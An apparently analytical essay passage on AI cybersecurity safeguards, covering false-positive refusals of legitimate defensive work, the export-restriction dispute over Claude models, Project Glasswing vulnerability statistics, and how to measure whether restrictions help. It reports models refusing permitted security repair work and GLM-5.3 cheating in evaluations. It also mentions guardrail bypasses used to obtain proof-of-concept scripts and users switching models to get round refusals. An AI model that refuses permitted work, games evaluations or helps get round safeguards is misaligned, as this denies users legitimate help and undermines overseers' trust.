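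A smaller case drew attention in November. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own project. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. He had also had trouble checking whether public proofs of concept would work against his services. He objected to Anthropic's verification programme because he would have to show ID, wait several days and let Anthropic keep his data, and might still be turned down. He finished the job with GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on a European hosting service. The model confirmed the flaw, helped him fix it and checked the fix.

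Anthropic's rules allow this kind of repair, so blocking it looks like a false positive. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, notes that the engineer does not say which Claude model he used. Anthropic says it is working to reduce false positives for secure coding.

Other defenders complained that they couldn't predict what a model would refuse. When a team at the security company ExtraHop asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a known Windows flaw, many models refused, and one major model refused however the team described the task. ExtraHop's Paul Giorgi told TechTarget that the limits vary from model to model. Security companies have responded by designing products that pass a refused request to another model, often an open-weight one. They also have other reasons to use several models. In Palo Alto Networks' tests, no single model detected more than 40%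 of the vulnerabilities.

A July TechCrunch report, summarised in OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, describes the same problem among network defenders and offensive security researchers.

All of this evidence is testimony, which shows that safeguards sometimes block legitimate work but not how often, because people whose requests go through have no reason to write about it. Several of the people testifying also sell security products. The refusal rates that Campbell and colleagues measured are too old to show how often safeguards block legitimate work now.

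Switching also has drawbacks. Cisco Talos warns that a team that runs its own model needs scarce hardware and specialist staff, though the engineer avoided this by using a hosting service. The replacement model may also behave worse. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 violated instructions in some evaluations by the security firm Irregular. A defender who gives such a model access to a clinic's network takes on a risk that a stricter model might have avoided.

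### The dispute over export restrictions

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government placed export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to OODA Loop, it did so at least partly because of a report that users could get around the models' guardrails. Axios adds that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called them. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the company had found a way to make Fable write proofs of concept.

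Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read a copy of the report that Anthropic had given her. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). She said that the researchers had tested the models on code with known or planted flaws, and that Fable 5 had declined one request but helped with repairs. The researchers then did further work by hand to produce scripts that test whether a repair succeeds, by her account. She said the model was working as intended for defence.

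The government's worry had some basis, because a script that tests a repair can also show that an unrepaired system is vulnerable. But the researchers started with flaws that somebody had already found or planted, and needed several manual steps. If her description is right, an attacker would have gained little. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models. If so, restricting two of those models would have left the same ability available elsewhere.

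Stamos organised an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse its decision. They feared that American developers would remove abilities defenders rely on, while Chinese developers kept theirs. Moussouris argued that any fix for the reported problem would make the model less useful to defenders.

Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 later in the year with its cautious classifiers, and by October it listed the newer Fable 5.1 as generally available. The dispute gave developers a reason to be strict, because a single reported bypass had put a whole product at risk, while a false alarm usually does no more than annoy a customer.

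### What vetted access has achieved

Anthropic reported in October that its Project Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. More than 33,000 flaws had a critical or high severity rating, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based the count on a survey that only some partners answered, and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate could be too high, because partners who found little may have been less likely to reply. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that fewer than half of those who did reply said how many flaws they had fixed.

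Anthropic publishes separate figures on flaws its own models have flagged. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the counts for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models flagged | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that external reviewers had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws those reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws marked as disclosed | 5,087 |
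| Flaws marked as fixed | 217 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure". That comparison is too harsh, since nobody can repair a flaw before hearing about it. About 4% of the flaws marked as disclosed have a recorded repair. Anthropic updates its records only occasionally, and Garrity counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so some repairs are probably missing from those records. VulnCheck, his employer, sells a service for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has an interest in showing that a long list of flaws is not enough.

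In the eight weeks before 2 November, the models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while the number of recorded repairs rose by 15. The number of duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw.

The backlog is probably worst among volunteers, since the large firms in Mosk's study kept up their pace of repairs. When the project began, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model but only $4 million in donations to the open-source security organisations that support these volunteers, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026).

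Anthropic's newer scanning service sends unreviewed reports to volunteers who opt in, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*. The volunteers who maintain cURL had to sort the reports themselves, and by November they had assessed 25 of the 34 published. They decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and rated the other six low in severity. That 24% confirmation rate is far below the 94% that external reviewers confirmed, though cURL is a mature project and some of the rejected reports may still describe ordinary bugs.

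Anthropic conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Attackers also exploit few of the flaws that people find. Garrity knew of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws, so the number found is a poor measure of how many attacks the project prevented.

Two other critics, Bruce Schneier and David Lie, wanted structured access for specialists such as control-systems engineers and people who work on medical device security. They argued in April, in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, that language models work best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers and operating systems. The companies with early access make that kind of software. The models are probably weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, where an attacker with specialist knowledge could make up for that weakness.

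One reader objected that the essay ignored the risk of wider access, such as professors sharing the model with graduate students. Another doubted that anyone needs such a powerful model to find flaws in medical or industrial software, because that software is so insecure. If the second reader is right, these specialists could do a lot with weaker models, and the problem is again that too few flaws get fixed.

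Anthropic has moved some way towards what Schneier and Lie wanted. Its lowest access tier is open to regional hospitals, municipal utilities and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, according to Todd.

### Whom do the restrictions stop?

Restrictions are easiest to justify for people who could not attack anyone without help. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long process of learning a profession also instils a moral code. Even if training does not make hackers honest, it delays them, and refusing to help untrained people preserves some of that delay.

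Safeguards stop people who ask openly for an attack. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 trials of multi-stage offensive operations. For users without approved access, its safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. They blocked 46 for the lowest tier of approved users and none for red teams, who completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. These results do not show how the safeguards would fare against someone who hides the purpose of a request. The trials also included no harmless requests, so they did not measure false alarms.

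Refusals also slow beginners down. Some of RAND's participants lost time to repeated follow-ups. Presumably some would-be criminals give up at that point, as do some students.

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, argues the opposite in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He thinks serious attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams watch those models for misuse, and open-weight models are only months behind and can be stripped of their safety training. He also argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. He would therefore make strong cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

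GLM-5.3 supports his claim about the gap. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues also found that its safeguards were easy to get around. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the finding about ability doesn't make Anthropic look good, because it means a rival nearly caught up with a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

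There is less evidence of what attackers have done with such models. Blanco reports that by early October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's files, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly tied to the model. But that is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. Britain's NCSC later found that attackers were often using cheap open models. Cisco Talos says that state-sponsored groups switched to models they run themselves after developers banned the groups, but it gives no figures.

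Saxe reads the threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as showing that AI has mostly improved existing tactics, especially reconnaissance and deceiving people. He takes this as a sign that no crisis justifies restrictions. A supporter of restrictions could answer that there is no crisis because the safeguards are working. The reports are not enough to settle this, because each developer sees only the use of its own models and cannot tell whether someone who left after a refusal gave up or switched to GLM-5.3.

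The restrictions probably do little against skilled or well-funded attackers and delay less capable ones by several months. The delay has some value for the newest models, since GPT-6.2 Astra can do things that Mythos Preview could not. But it protects people only if defenders use the time to fix flaws, and judging by the Glasswing records, many have not managed to. Once an open model can do the same work, blocking it elsewhere mostly burdens people who follow the rules, along with any criminals who don't switch to the open model.

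### The missing figures

The first missing figure is the share of legitimate requests that safeguards block. Suppose 1% of 100,000 security requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 10% of the rest. It blocks 950 malicious requests and 9,900 legitimate ones, so about nine in ten blocked requests are legitimate. If it blocked only 1% of legitimate requests, about half would be. Anthropic and OpenAI could publish such rates for each access tier if they let outside specialists judge a random sample of blocked requests. Schneier and Lie called for developers to disclose such aggregate results. Cisco Talos urges security teams to record their own refusal rates, which would help check the developers' figures.

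The false-alarm rate would not show whether the 950 malicious users did less harm. To learn that, researchers would need to know what people do after a refusal. A developer can see who applies for verification, who rephrases the request and who closes the account, but not who moves to another model. Police could help by recording which models convicted attackers tried first and why they switched. If most switched models within a day, the case for blocking would be much weaker.

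A developer could also run an experiment on low-risk requests, such as searches for common flaws. It could randomly block some borderline requests and answer others with extra monitoring, then compare how many users in each group later engaged in clear misuse and how many repaired a flaw. The experiment would miss whatever users did elsewhere. No responsible developer would try it with requests for new exploits, but the engineer's request in November was for this kind of low-risk work.
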